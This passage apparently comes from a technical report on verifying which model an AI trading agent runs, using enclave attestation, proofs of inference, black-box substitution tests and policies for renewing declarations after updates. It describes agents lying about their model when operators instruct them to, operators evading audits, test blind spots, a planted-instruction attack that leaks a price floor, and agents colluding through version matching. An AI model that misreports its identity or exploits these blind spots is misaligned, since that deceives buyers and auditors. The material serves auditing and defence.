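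A buyer can't tell from a matching hash how the model behaves, so Imamura proposes attesting a test of the model as well. A provider would load its weights into an enclave together with a public testing program, which could measure, for example, how well the model resists planted instructions. The enclave would then sign a statement linking the score to the hash of the weights. A buyer who later saw the same hash in a seller's report could look up the score without seeing the weights. Imamura's prototype did this only for a short program and a security scanner. A language model would need an enclave that includes a GPU.

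A provider could also run twenty tests and publish only the one that went well. Imamura therefore advises buyers to specify in advance which test they require. A café chain would want a test that resembles its own business, because a model's resistance to planted instructions is weak evidence of whether it keeps delivery promises.

All of this assumes that the chip is secure. People with physical access to machines have defeated this kind of hardware, and an operator that owns the seller's machine has that access and is also the party whose honesty is in question. Imamura recommends that a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, host the enclaves that build and test software, and the same reasoning applies to the seller's agent. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can accept particular devices instead of every device from one manufacturer. The café chain could therefore accept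 reports only from machines that a cloud company vouches for, and refuse reports from a server in the wholesaler's office.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference can replace the chip's signature. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, and then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produce that output from the given input. Faking the proof with different weights is computationally infeasible, so the check works regardless of who owns the machine.

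Such proofs are still slow and expensive compared with an enclave. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that proving a request of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost 6.4 cents and took 92.5 seconds on one GPU for Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized downloadable model. Across the models tested, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they covered. If a coffee negotiation involved ten such requests, proving all of them would cost 64 cents and take about a quarter of an hour. The buyer would also have to download about 135 megabytes per request and spend 19 seconds checking each proof. Other systems are in the same range. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, and slowdowns of ten to a thousand times where the developers reported them.

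Sable's proofs would gradually reveal the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and, according to Solberg, handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, though, each proof checks only one token of the output.

Both systems prove the computation of a modified model that uses whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary inference varies slightly between runs. In Solberg's test on a standard set of texts, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. An operator would therefore have to serve the modified model to customers rather than add proofs to its existing service.

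Faster methods check only part of the computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a full record of the computation, then opens a small part for inspection. An older system needed 388 seconds to prove an entire run of Llama-2-7B. Song's FlashProve-Next also tests random samples and works with the model as the provider serves it. At its default settings, however, a provider could let a cheaper model write just under half of every response and still pass. Lowering that tolerance from a half to a tenth requires more samples and about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

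The café chain orders beans weekly and they take days to arrive, so it could wait a quarter of an hour for full proofs, provided the wholesaler used a downloadable model. An enclave is currently more practical for agents that trade in seconds, because they cannot wait that long.

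## Testing the declared model from outside

Few agents come with a hardware report, so a counterparty that doubts a declaration usually has to judge from the agent's behaviour. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one declared. It can be deliberate, for example to save money, or accidental, as when an alias starts pointing to another model. Most research on detecting substitution concerns a provider that might cheat an operator who pays for a named model. The café chain is one step further from the provider, because it deals with a finished agent that also has the operator's prompt and tools.

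### Asking the agent

The easiest check is to ask the agent which model it runs. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Say Shibboleth* on agents that attack computer systems. They built decoy services that appeared to hold passwords and keys, and an agent had to fill in a field with its model's name to get in. Across 15 models and three decoys, the first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs. Many of the wrong answers were names of retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models wrongly gave the name of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot from October 2024 at least once.

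A simple rule raised the figure to 89%. It skips placeholders and names that agents often claim falsely, then accepts the first model name that remains. The rule suits the attackers in this experiment, who all ran recent models, but it would wrongly reject an honest answer from a sales agent that ran one of the older models on the list.

In a smaller comparison with five models, the required field produced the true name in 14 of 15 runs. An instruction planted in the service's text, telling the agent to report its model, produced the true name in none of 30 runs, and the agents recognised it as an attack. The café chain would therefore do better to put a model field in its order form than to hide the request in other text.

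Asking an agent which model it runs fails if the operator has told it to lie. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, the share of correct names fell from 95% to 8%. The researchers could still identify the right model in 77% of these runs by comparing the agent's writing with stored samples from known models, against 81% without the instruction. Those runs covered only one task, however. Across all 15 models and seven kinds of task, writing alone identified the right model only about half the time.

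The answer also contains little detail. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four downloadable models about their identity 500 times each. The models named their family and developer, but when asked directly about their size or quantisation, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The agents in the decoy experiment were more specific, probably because the scaffold around a model often contains the model's full name. If so, an agent whose settings contain an alias would report only the alias.

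Asking the agent which model it runs is still a useful check for honest mistakes. If the wholesaler's card lists one model and its agent names another, the café chain has good reason to write to the operator.

### Evidence from ordinary conversation

A buyer can also try to identify the model from the messages it already receives. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, had one model hold short conversations with agents on 70 topics, including customer support and negotiation. A classifier then used word choice and punctuation to identify which of six models was behind an agent, with 98% accuracy. It distinguished two sizes of the same open-weight OpenAI model 95% of the time. But the classifier can only choose among the models in its training data, so if the wholesaler moved to a model released last week, the classifier would still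 label it as one of the six.

Their second method needs no samples from the seller's model. It takes two conversations and scores how likely it is that the same agent wrote both, so the café chain could compare this Monday's negotiation with last Monday's. In the main test, the agents ran the same model with different system prompts, which the researchers considered the hardest case. They measured how often a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching one, where guessing gives 50%. The method reached 77% with one conversation from each agent, 83% with five and 94% with fifty.

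The method is less reliable for deciding whether two agents match than those percentages suggest. White and colleagues also set a threshold at which it wrongly matched about a tenth of the pairs from different agents. At that threshold, with one conversation from each agent, it recognised only 37% of the true matches. Fifty conversations raised this to 76%, but the café chain negotiates once a week and would need almost a year to collect fifty from the new agent.

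The method also worked on five real airline chatbots, scoring 87% from one comparison and 93% from fifty combined. Telling two airlines' chatbots apart is probably easier than noticing that one airline has updated its own. Even with a correct result, the café chain would know only that something about the agent had changed, which could be the model or a few lines of the prompt.

A model can also do the judging. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a model talks to an unknown partner and must decide whether it is another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. Nine models played 2,160 games. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 81% of the time, while GPT-5.4 was right 55% of the time and Mistral Large 45%. Longer conversations helped the strong judges.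 For example, Claude Opus 4.6 detected Gemini's imitation in 40% of games with one turn and in 90% with three or more.

If the wholesaler declared Claude Opus 4.6, the café chain could pay for access to the same model and have it question the wholesaler's agent. The game's results may not carry over, though, because its judges could ask about anything, including mathematics and the partner's own habits, while a sales agent may refuse to discuss anything but coffee. Most of the nine models also came from different companies, so the game barely tested whether judges can tell one release from the next.

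A service that agents connect to can also learn about the scaffold. Pasquini and colleagues ran a separate experiment with four scaffolds and correctly identified the attacking one in 92% of runs. Their clues included how long the agent waited for a slow reply and whether it sent several requests at once. The café chain could see some of this in its server's records, but it would need to know how each scaffold normally behaves to identify the one in use.

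### Testing whether two sets of outputs match

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one unexpected reply proves little. Statistical tests therefore compare many replies. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted reference copy of the declared model, then checks whether one model could plausibly have written both sets of replies.

Suppose an auditor asks the reference copy and the suspected service 100 times each to describe a coffee in one word. The reference copy answers "smooth" 60 times and the suspected service 40 times. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the auditor mixes all 200 answers, deals them into two random piles of 100 and counts "smooth" in each pile, then repeats the process thousands of times. A gap of 20 or more appears in fewer than 1 in 100 deals, so chance is a poor explanation.

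Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest services that the test flags, and researchers usually set it at 5%. The power is the share of real substitutions that the test catches.

Cai and colleagues found that most available methods for detecting model substitution failed on quantised copies. They trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models to distinguish the original from an 8-bit copy. Accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than chance, whereas similar classifiers reach about 98% when the models are unrelated. Exam-style tests were no more useful. Llama-3-70B solved 88.4% of a set of school maths problems at full precision and 87.5% at 8 bits, a difference within the noise.

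Another test compared replies character by character or token by token, using the same shuffling as the coffee example. It had little power on smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised copy, it flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

Cai and colleagues found that the strongest evidence available without special hardware was the list of probabilities some providers return with each word. Even small changes to a model's weights alter these probabilities, but they also vary slightly between machines. A counterparty never receives them, because an agent sends only the finished text.

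Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more out of each reply. Their test has four steps:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the suspected service, once each.
2. Run the reference copy 100 times on every prompt.
3. Score each reply by how predictable its words are to the reference copy, and find where the service's reply ranks among the 100 reference replies.
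4. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly.

If the service runs the declared model, its reply is as likely to rank 5th as 50th or 95th. Ranks that bunch together suggest a different model. The test needs only one reply per prompt from the service, and the prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily single them out.

The researchers varied the share of substituted replies from none to all and averaged the test's detection rate over that range. The test caught 4-bit copies of three small models 39%, 59% and 64% of the time. For 8-bit copies the figures were 5%, 5% and 13%, barely above the false-alarm rate. When a hidden system prompt told the model to ignore its safety rules, the test caught it in 86% to 90% of trials. That is useful to someone who suspects tampering, but it means a flag doesn't show whether the model or the prompt changed.

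Trivial differences can also cause a test to flag a service. One provider's service left out the space at the start of every reply, and the older token-by-token test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

### When only some replies come from a substitute

Suppose each of the seller's replies has an independent 10% chance of coming from a substitute, such as a fallback model. The chance that n replies all come from the declared model is 0.9ⁿ. For 22 replies this is just under 10%, so the café chain would need 22 replies for a 90% chance of receiving at least one from the substitute. If the seller's agent sends six messages in each Monday's negotiation, the chain has a 47% chance of receiving one on the first Monday and needs four Mondays to collect at least 22 replies.

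A tester who receives a substitute's reply may not recognise it, because the declared model could have written most of the same sentences. A test therefore needs many more than 22 requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 200, and in this example the substitute would answer about 20 of them.

Their test runs the declared model over each reply to measure how surprising the wording is. Honest providers use different sampling settings, which makes a whole batch of replies more or less surprising. The test first corrects for that shift, then counts the replies that still stand out. It flags the service if the count exceeds a limit, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 in the main experiments. The researchers set the limit by running genuine copies of the model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

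The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on any of the 26 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) that the researchers classed as honest. With 10% of replies substituted, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The rank test of Zhu and colleagues and the token-by-token test caught none of the 10% substitutions once the researchers had calibrated them to allow the same range of honest configurations. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

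The test is weakest when the substitute is the previous release of the same model, which is the case closest to the café chain's problem. When Qwen3.8-27B was declared but Qwen3.6-27B wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution 33% of the time with short replies and 69% with longer ones. When the old model's longer replies came from its developer's own platform, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies substituted.

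The correction for honest settings also has limits. When Mei and colleagues' set of legitimate configurations left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits with short replies. Even with the full set, it flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones.

### Comparing choices of tool

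Nearly every agent has a system prompt from its operator, so a test is poorly suited to agents if adding a prompt can cause a false positive. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on five small models in *AgentProv*. They kept the weights unchanged and added one of three system prompts: a single space, a one-line greeting to the model, or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. In 15 comparisons, the token-by-token test wrongly reported a different model 10 times and the rank test 8 times. The single space caused this error in the token-by-token test on three of the five models.

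The paper's own method examines which tools a model picks rather than the wording. Each prompt offers several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and makes a neutral request, such as to schedule a meeting. Training gives models stable preferences among such tools. The test runs 20 situations 50 times each, for 1,000 queries, and compares the choices with those of the reference copy. It raised one false alarm in the 15 comparisons with added prompts, and it told apart all 630 possible pairs among 36 downloadable models.

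The method also works on some closed models, because the developer's official service can act as the reference. Wang and colleagues used it to distinguish every pair among nine OpenAI models, then confirmed that a reseller's versions of all nine matched OpenAI's own. An operator can therefore check a reseller, but can't use the method to check whether OpenAI itself is serving the version it names, because there is no independent copy to compare with.

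Results on real services are harder to judge because nobody outside the companies running them knows which results are right. On nine endpoints run by other companies, the tool test accepted seven as genuine, the rank test two and the token-by-token test one. An earlier study using the token-by-token test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, but some of those may have been honest services with an extra prompt. The tool test can be too lenient, since it accepted a service that used the genuine model for half the requests and a smaller one for the rest.

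The café chain's main obstacle is access. The tester has to supply the list of tools and see which one the model calls. The café chain can't do either through a sales conversation, because the wholesaler's agent already has its own tools and its calls are hidden from the buyer. The wholesaler's operator could run the test on its provider, or let an auditor do it.

### How often an accusation is right

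Even a good test can produce mostly false accusations if few agents misdeclare their model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents do so, and a test detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it would flag 16 agents correctly and 49 wrongly, so about 75% of its accusations would be false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model declared | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Right model declared | 49 | 931 | 980 |
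| All agents | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged agents (about 25%) had declared the wrong model, so a buyer that publicly accused all 65 would be wrong about 49 of them. A pass is more reliable, since only 4 of the 935 agents that passed (0.4%) had declared the wrong model.

In the earlier coffee calculation, the café chain should stop ordering once the chance of facing the unreliable version passes 47%. If every misdeclared agent ran that version, a flag that is right 25% of the time would put the chance at 25%, too low to justify cancelling the order. The flag might still justify paying a service to hold the money until delivery, or asking the operator for its provider's records.

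The same flag is much more likely to be right when the café chain already has grounds for suspicion. If the chain initially sees a 30% chance that the new version is running, a flag raises that to 87%. That much initial suspicion is reasonable in some markets. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers and found that 45.83% failed an identity check. If that share of endpoints had really misdeclared their models, a flag from the 80% test would be right 93% of the time. However, the true share is uncertain because the identity check can also make mistakes.

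Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. If they are, a second test would flag about 13 of the 16 guilty agents again and 2 or 3 of the 49 innocent ones, so 84% of the agents flagged twice would be guilty. But if a harmless line in the system prompt caused the first false alarm, repeating the test would probably raise it again. A second check should use a different kind of evidence. For example, if the first test examined wording, the second could examine tool choices.

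### What an auditor can test and a buyer cannot

An auditor can send thousands of queries, choose the prompts and often fix the sampling settings, but the café chain receives perhaps six messages a week. At that rate, collecting the 1,000 replies used in the tool test would take more than three years. Sending 1,000 queries at once would look like an attack, and the wholesaler might reasonably block the account.

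The tool test is much less accurate with a smaller sample. It separated up to 92% of model pairs with 100 queries, but 37% with 25.

The other difference is that an auditor testing a downloadable model can run the published weights as a reference copy. For a closed model, the café chain could buy access to the declared version, but it doesn't have the wholesaler's system prompt or tools, so the replies would differ from the wholesaler's even if the declaration were true. If the model is no longer on sale, there may be no reference at all. In practice, a buyer can ask for a recent result from an auditor who tested the model through the operator's own account. Even a recent result can mislead, because a dishonest operator that recognises an audit can run the declared model until the audit ends.

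The table sets out what each side can conclude about four possible claims.

| Claim | A buyer with a few messages | An auditor with hundreds of queries and a reference copy |
|---|---|---|
| Family of models | The agent's answer and its writing are fair evidence if the family is a known one | Strong evidence from most tests |
| Exact version | Only the agent's answer, which is worthless if the operator has told it to lie | Strong evidence from tool choices if one model handles everything; weak if the previous release writes a small share of replies |
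| Quantisation | Almost nothing | Some evidence of 4-bit weights from the rank test; hardly any of 8-bit weights |
| System prompt | A weak sign of change from one conversation, a better one from dozens | Tests of wording react to a changed prompt but can't tell it from a changed model; the tool test mostly ignores it |

An auditor can't learn the new instructions from a flag, just as they can't from a changed prompt hash. Combining two tests can narrow down the cause. If the auditor finds that an agent's wording has changed but the underlying model's tool choices have not, a new prompt is more likely than a new model.

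The evidence that outside tests can identify the exact version is strongest for a complete swap between clearly different models and weakest for a partial swap between neighbouring releases. Whoever reports a pass should therefore list the alternatives the test could have detected. A result of "consistent with Qwen3.8-27B" is little help to a buyer worried about Qwen3.6-27B if the test would have missed that model two times out of three.

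Claims about precision are the hardest to check from outside. A seller that promises 16-bit weights and serves 8-bit ones would pass nearly every test described here, so a buyer who cares about that difference needs hardware attestation or an auditor who can inspect the server.

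## Keeping the declaration true when the model changes

A signed card, a hardware report and an auditor's test all describe the seller's agent as it was on one date, and the next update can make any of them wrong. Keeping a declaration true through an update takes work from the provider, the operator and the buyer.

### A planned update, step by step

Suppose the wholesaler's agent runs Claude Opus 4.5. On 23 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers that it would retire this model on 22 January 2027 and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. An orderly change could then go as follows:

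1. The provider announces the retirement and dates it. Anthropic did so 60 days ahead, which is the minimum it promises for publicly released models.
2. In December, the operator tests Opus 5.5 with its own prompt and tools while Opus 4.5 keeps serving buyers. OpenAI advises its own customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the output, speed and cost. A seller's operator should also test what buyers care about, such as whether the agent promises only stock that exists.
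3. On Monday 4 January, the operator tells buyers that the model will change on Wednesday 13 January.
4. On the 13th, the operator switches the model. In the same automated step it signs a new declaration and obtains new evidence to support it.
5. The operator revokes the old declaration and evidence. It keeps copies with their start and end dates, because a dispute over a December order would turn on what the agent ran in December.
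6. On Monday 18 January, the café chain's agent reads the new name before making an offer. The chain retests the agent, perhaps with a small order, and decides which of its earlier arrangements still stand.

Existing deals still bind the wholesaler after the model changes, but the café chain should reconsider any arrangements it based on the old model's record, such as paying in advance or accepting small offers from the seller's agent without an employee reading them. A supply contract could suspend these arrangements when the version changes and restore them after three good deliveries.

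How an operator revokes old evidence depends on the form of the evidence. The operator can replace a signed card on its own website, but a copy in a directory stays valid until it expires or the operator withdraws the signing key. For a hardware report, the verifier has to remove the old hash from the values it accepts. Revocation protects only buyers who check for it, so each declaration should also have an early expiry date.

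Switching to a new model can also force a change in settings. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward reject any temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is) other than the default. An operator that had lowered the temperature on Opus 4.5 to make its agent more predictable can't do so on Opus 5.5, so the switch would change both the weights and the sampling for its buyers at the same time.

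### How much warning the operator gets

Providers differ in how long they keep an old model available and in what they let an operator check.

| Provider | Minimum notice before retiring a model | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | A `shutdown_date` field in the list of models |
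| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | An export of its own usage, by key and model |
| Google | Two weeks for previews | A `modelVersion` field in replies |

These periods apply only when a model is retired. An operator that uses an alias can get a new model much sooner, and Google recommends that most apps in commercial use name a specific stable model instead.

Actual notice can be shorter than OpenAI's policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, although neither looks like a preview or a specialised variant. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but the announcement table doesn't show whether either reason applied.

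A shutdown notice can also leave an operator unsure which model names will stop working. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company using `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would shut down along with that snapshot. The notice it quoted listed only dated names and gave the date as 10 December 2026. OpenAI's documentation gives 11 December and lists both names, so switching to the alias would not avoid the shutdown.

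Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service for Claude models set their own retirement schedules, so an operator that reaches Claude through either one can't rely on Anthropic's dates.

Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. This is inconvenient for the wholesaler, but unless the operator has set up a fallback, the agent stops instead of switching to a model that the card doesn't name. If a provider redirects the old name to a newer model, the agent keeps running, but the declaration becomes false.

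The operator also needs an accurate internal record of which model each agent runs. EventCatalog is a tool companies use to catalogue their software, and its *Model metadata* documentation describes a record of each agent's model provider, name and version. All three fields are optional, and people fill them in by hand. One of the documentation's examples pairs `claude-sonnet-4-5` with the version `20241022`, a date that belongs to Claude 3.5 models. The Sonnet 4.5 snapshot is dated 29 September 2025. If an operator copied its public declaration from such a record, the signed declaration would contain the same error. Like the card, the record should come from the agent's own settings, and the operator should compare it regularly with the provider's usage data.

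### A dated name that moved

In spring 2025, developers could request a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. When Google released a newer preview on 6 May, it redirected the March name to the May model. Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, mentioned the redirect in one sentence and told developers they did not need to do anything. Developers who missed the post kept requesting the March model by its date and received the May model.

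In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, developers reported several signs of the change. One team found that many of its internal tests now failed and that replies took much longer. Another developer checked a public benchmark of how well models recall long stories. The March and May preview names now had nearly the same score, while an experimental endpoint that still ran the March model scored much higher.

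The API's replies also included the name of the model that had answered, in a field called `modelVersion`. A developer in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) used this field to check that the experimental endpoint still ran the March model. Others did not want to trust a name supplied by the company they were checking, so they sent identical requests with the randomness set as low as possible and compared the text, word probabilities and lengths of the replies.

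These comparisons also showed that on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, the March preview name still led to the March model. The same dated name therefore referred to different models on two Google services at the same time, so a declaration should name the service as well as the model.

The May preview's name was later redirected too. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer noticed that the output had become less detailed and less accurate, and resembled the production model's. A reply in the thread confirmed that the name now pointed to `gemini-2.5-pro`.

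The complaints about quality are mostly anecdotal, and both names belonged to preview models, for which Google promises less stability than for its stable models. The first redirect is not in doubt, because Google announced it. The café chain could not have run any of these checks, because it never sees the API's replies. The wholesaler's operator could have saved `modelVersion` with every reply and set an alarm for any value that differed from its declaration. This would take almost no effort and would catch redirects that the provider reports honestly, but it would miss changes to the software around the model, which Anthropic can make without changing the model's name.

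### How long a declaration stays wrong

Suppose the seller's model changes every 30 days and the operator renews its evidence every 24 hours, on a schedule unrelated to the updates. An update is equally likely to fall at any point between two renewals, so the evidence is wrong for 12 hours on average after each update, or about 1.7% of the 720 hours between updates. In general, if the operator renews every T hours and the model changes every U hours, the evidence is wrong for a share T/(2U) of the time, as long as T is no greater than U.

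| Renewal | Average time wrong after an update | Share of time wrong | Weekly orders affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | None | 0% | 0 |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 0.07% | 0.04 |
| Every 24 hours | 12 hours | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| Every 7 days | 3.5 days | 12% | 6 |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 50% | 26 |
| Never, after a first report on the day of an update | Until somebody replaces it | 92% of the first year | 48 |

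For the café chain, moving from monthly to daily renewal removes about 25 of the 26 yearly orders placed on an out-of-date declaration, and moving from daily to hourly removes less than one more. An agent that trades every few seconds has a stronger reason to renew hourly, because it could make thousands of deals in 12 hours.

A one-off attestation becomes wrong when the operator first updates the model, and stays wrong unless the operator restores the old one. It suits a model that the operator has promised not to change, or a single large purchase if the buyer requests the attestation just before signing. Attesting every reply avoids the gaps that periodic renewal leaves, but only if each reply's evidence covers the weights in use at that moment.

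The 50% for monthly renewal is an average, and the actual figure depends on timing. If an operator renews the day after each update, its declaration is wrong for one day in 30; if it renews the day before, the declaration is wrong for 29. Reissuing the declaration as part of each update avoids the problem for every change the operator knows about. Scheduled renewal is still needed for changes it doesn't know about, but it helps only if the operator rechecks the model rather than just signing the old name with a new date.

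### Access tokens that repeat the old name

McGuinness's OAuth profile has explicit rules for reissuing evidence. As before, the café chain's agent logs in, its platform usually acts as the attester, and the wholesaler relies on the model name in the access token.

If the primary model changes, the attester must issue fresh evidence before the agent obtains any more tokens. Tokens already in use keep the old name until they expire. In the draft's example, evidence is valid for 5 minutes and an access token for 30. If the agent obtained a token at 8:59 and the platform changed its model at 9:00, the wholesaler would see the old name until 9:29. If the platform also broke the rule and let the agent present its old evidence again, the wrong name could last until about 9:35. The server can't detect this, so the wholesaler has to rely on the attester to follow the rule.

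Refresh tokens can keep the wrong model name in use for much longer. An agent can use a refresh token to replace an expired access token without repeating the full login. The draft lets the server issue the new access token without asking for new evidence. The new token then repeats the model name recorded at the first login, even if the attester has since issued fresh evidence. An agent that stayed logged in this way for 30 days would be back in the table's 50% row, even though none of its access tokens was more than half an hour old.

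McGuinness recommends that servers require fresh evidence at every refresh when current information matters, and keep access tokens short-lived compared with the time between model changes. With 30-minute tokens and an attester that follows the rules, the name would be wrong for an average of 15 minutes per update, or about 0.03% of the time. The evidence must also be short-lived. Some attesters issue evidence that lasts for hours or days, and the agent's proof at each login that it still holds its key doesn't show which model it is running.

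The session's identifier stays the same when the model changes, so the wholesaler also has to watch the model field and can't assume that the same identifier means the same agent. The draft lets a server revoke one session's access without cutting off the platform's other agents. This is meant for sessions that misbehave, but a platform could also use it on the day of an update to end every session that still carries the old model's name.

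### Gradual rollouts and emergency fixes

An operator may move its buyers to a new model in stages, so that a fault affects only some of them. While both versions are in use, a declaration that names only one is wrong for some sessions. Listing both is accurate but less useful. In the earlier calculation, an average deal was worth 7 − 15p to the café chain, where p was the chance of facing the less reliable new version. If the new version handles 10% of sessions, the average is 5.5. At 50% it is −0.5, and a chain that can't tell which version it faces should stop ordering.

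The operator can solve this by keeping each session on one version and naming that version when the session starts. The OAuth profile suits this arrangement because every session has its own evidence. Splitting individual requests between the versions works less well, since the old one can remain the "primary" model while the new one handles more and more of the requests. Keeping each buyer on the same version from week to week also helps, because the buyer's records then describe one model. If the operator abandons the rollout, it should issue a new declaration for the old version rather than reinstate the revoked one. Otherwise the record won't show the weeks when the new version was answering.

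An urgent safety fix can't wait for this procedure. Suppose the provider discovers that a sentence planted in an email makes the model reveal its operator's price floor. Giving buyers nine days' notice before switching would leave the flaw open to attackers for that time. The operator should switch first, issue within minutes a new declaration marked as an emergency change, and run its full tests afterwards. The notice should name the new version but not describe the flaw, because other operators may still be running the old version.

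Until those tests are finished, the café chain should treat the agent as one it has no record of, and perhaps pay to have its money held until delivery. Revoking the old declaration matters more here than in a planned update, because a buyer that still accepts the old version is exposed to a known security flaw. Operators could abuse the exception by calling every change an emergency, so a contract could require them to produce the provider's security notice within a few days.

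### Suspending the agent until it passes new tests

*Recursive Governance*, a July 2026 proposal for financial institutions, takes a stricter approach with its suspension rule. How much testing a suspended agent must pass before it returns depends on its tier. An agent's tier rises with the harm it could do, its freedom from human review and the power of its tools. The two higher tiers allow no waiver.

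| | Tier 1 (highest risk) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a new model version | Hourly | Daily | Weekly |
| Sample runs for the new baseline | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| Runs a person must read (10%) | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that a fault in 1% of runs appears at least once | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The last row follows from the number of runs. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of 200 independent runs is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even when the fault does appear, somebody has to notice it, and people read only a tenth of the runs.

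The tier depends on a score, which is 60% of the product of potential harm (1 to 10) and autonomy (1 to 5), plus 40% of a score for tools. If the wholesaler's agent rated 6 for harm, 4 for autonomy and 5.5 for tools, it would score 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 16.6. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, so the operator would need 200 runs and somebody to read 20 of them, which would take a little over three hours at ten minutes each.

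The larger cost is lost trading. If retesting takes two days and the model changes every 30, the agent is out of service for almost 7% of the time. This might not affect the wholesaler if neither day is a Monday, but an agent that sells around the clock would lose business. Other agents may also have to stop. In the paper's simulation of 17 connected agents, one that failed its tests blocked six others that depended on it. The paper doesn't make clear whether an agent suspended for a version change would block others in the same way.

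The simulation used artificial data, with no language model and no version change, so it doesn't show how many bad updates the rule would catch. The argument for the rule is that monitoring software compares an agent with its past behaviour, and the old model's behaviour is a poor standard for the new one. That argument is sound, but it doesn't require suspending the agent at every version change. An operator that pins a snapshot can complete all 200 runs on the new version while the old one is still trading, then switch without a break. Suspension is worthwhile mainly after changes the operator didn't plan, such as a moved alias, a redirected name or an emergency fix.

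The operator should suspend an agent only when the model version it calls has changed. The paper describes the rule as a response to a provider releasing a new version, but a release doesn't affect an agent pinned to an older snapshot. The paper also calls for suspending an agent whenever the hash of its prompt differs from the registered one, which would suspend an agent every day if its prompt contained the day's prices.

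A milder response would keep the wholesaler's agent running but require an employee to approve each offer until the tests are done. The café chain would still get its beans on Monday, and the new model could not commit the wholesaler to anything on its own.

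## Acting on a verified version: cooperation, exploitation and collusion

A café chain that can verify which version the seller runs can use that to decide whether to order. If the seller can verify the buyer's version too, each side can make its conduct depend on the version the other runs. This allows some deals that neither side could safely make otherwise. It also gives each side new ways to exploit the other, or to collude with it against a third party.

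### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma from Affonso's experiments, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The payoff is 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two rational players therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how players who act through software can cooperate in a single round, with no later round in which to retaliate. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's text before it moves. Both players can then submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most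 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it, which here is 1. Matching programs can therefore hold both sides to an unfair agreement. For example, if the buyer's program always cooperates and the seller's does so half the time, the buyer averages 1.5 and the seller 4. The buyer still has no reason to switch programs, because switching would bring it at most 1.

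### What a harmless patch does

Suppose the café chain's agent and the wholesaler's agent run identical software and compare hashes instead of full texts. On Wednesday, the wholesaler's operator installs a patch that corrects a spelling mistake in an error message, which changes its agent's hash. The following Monday, each agent finds that the hashes differ, so both defect and each side earns 1 instead of 3. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the exact-copy arrangement fragile for this kind of reason.

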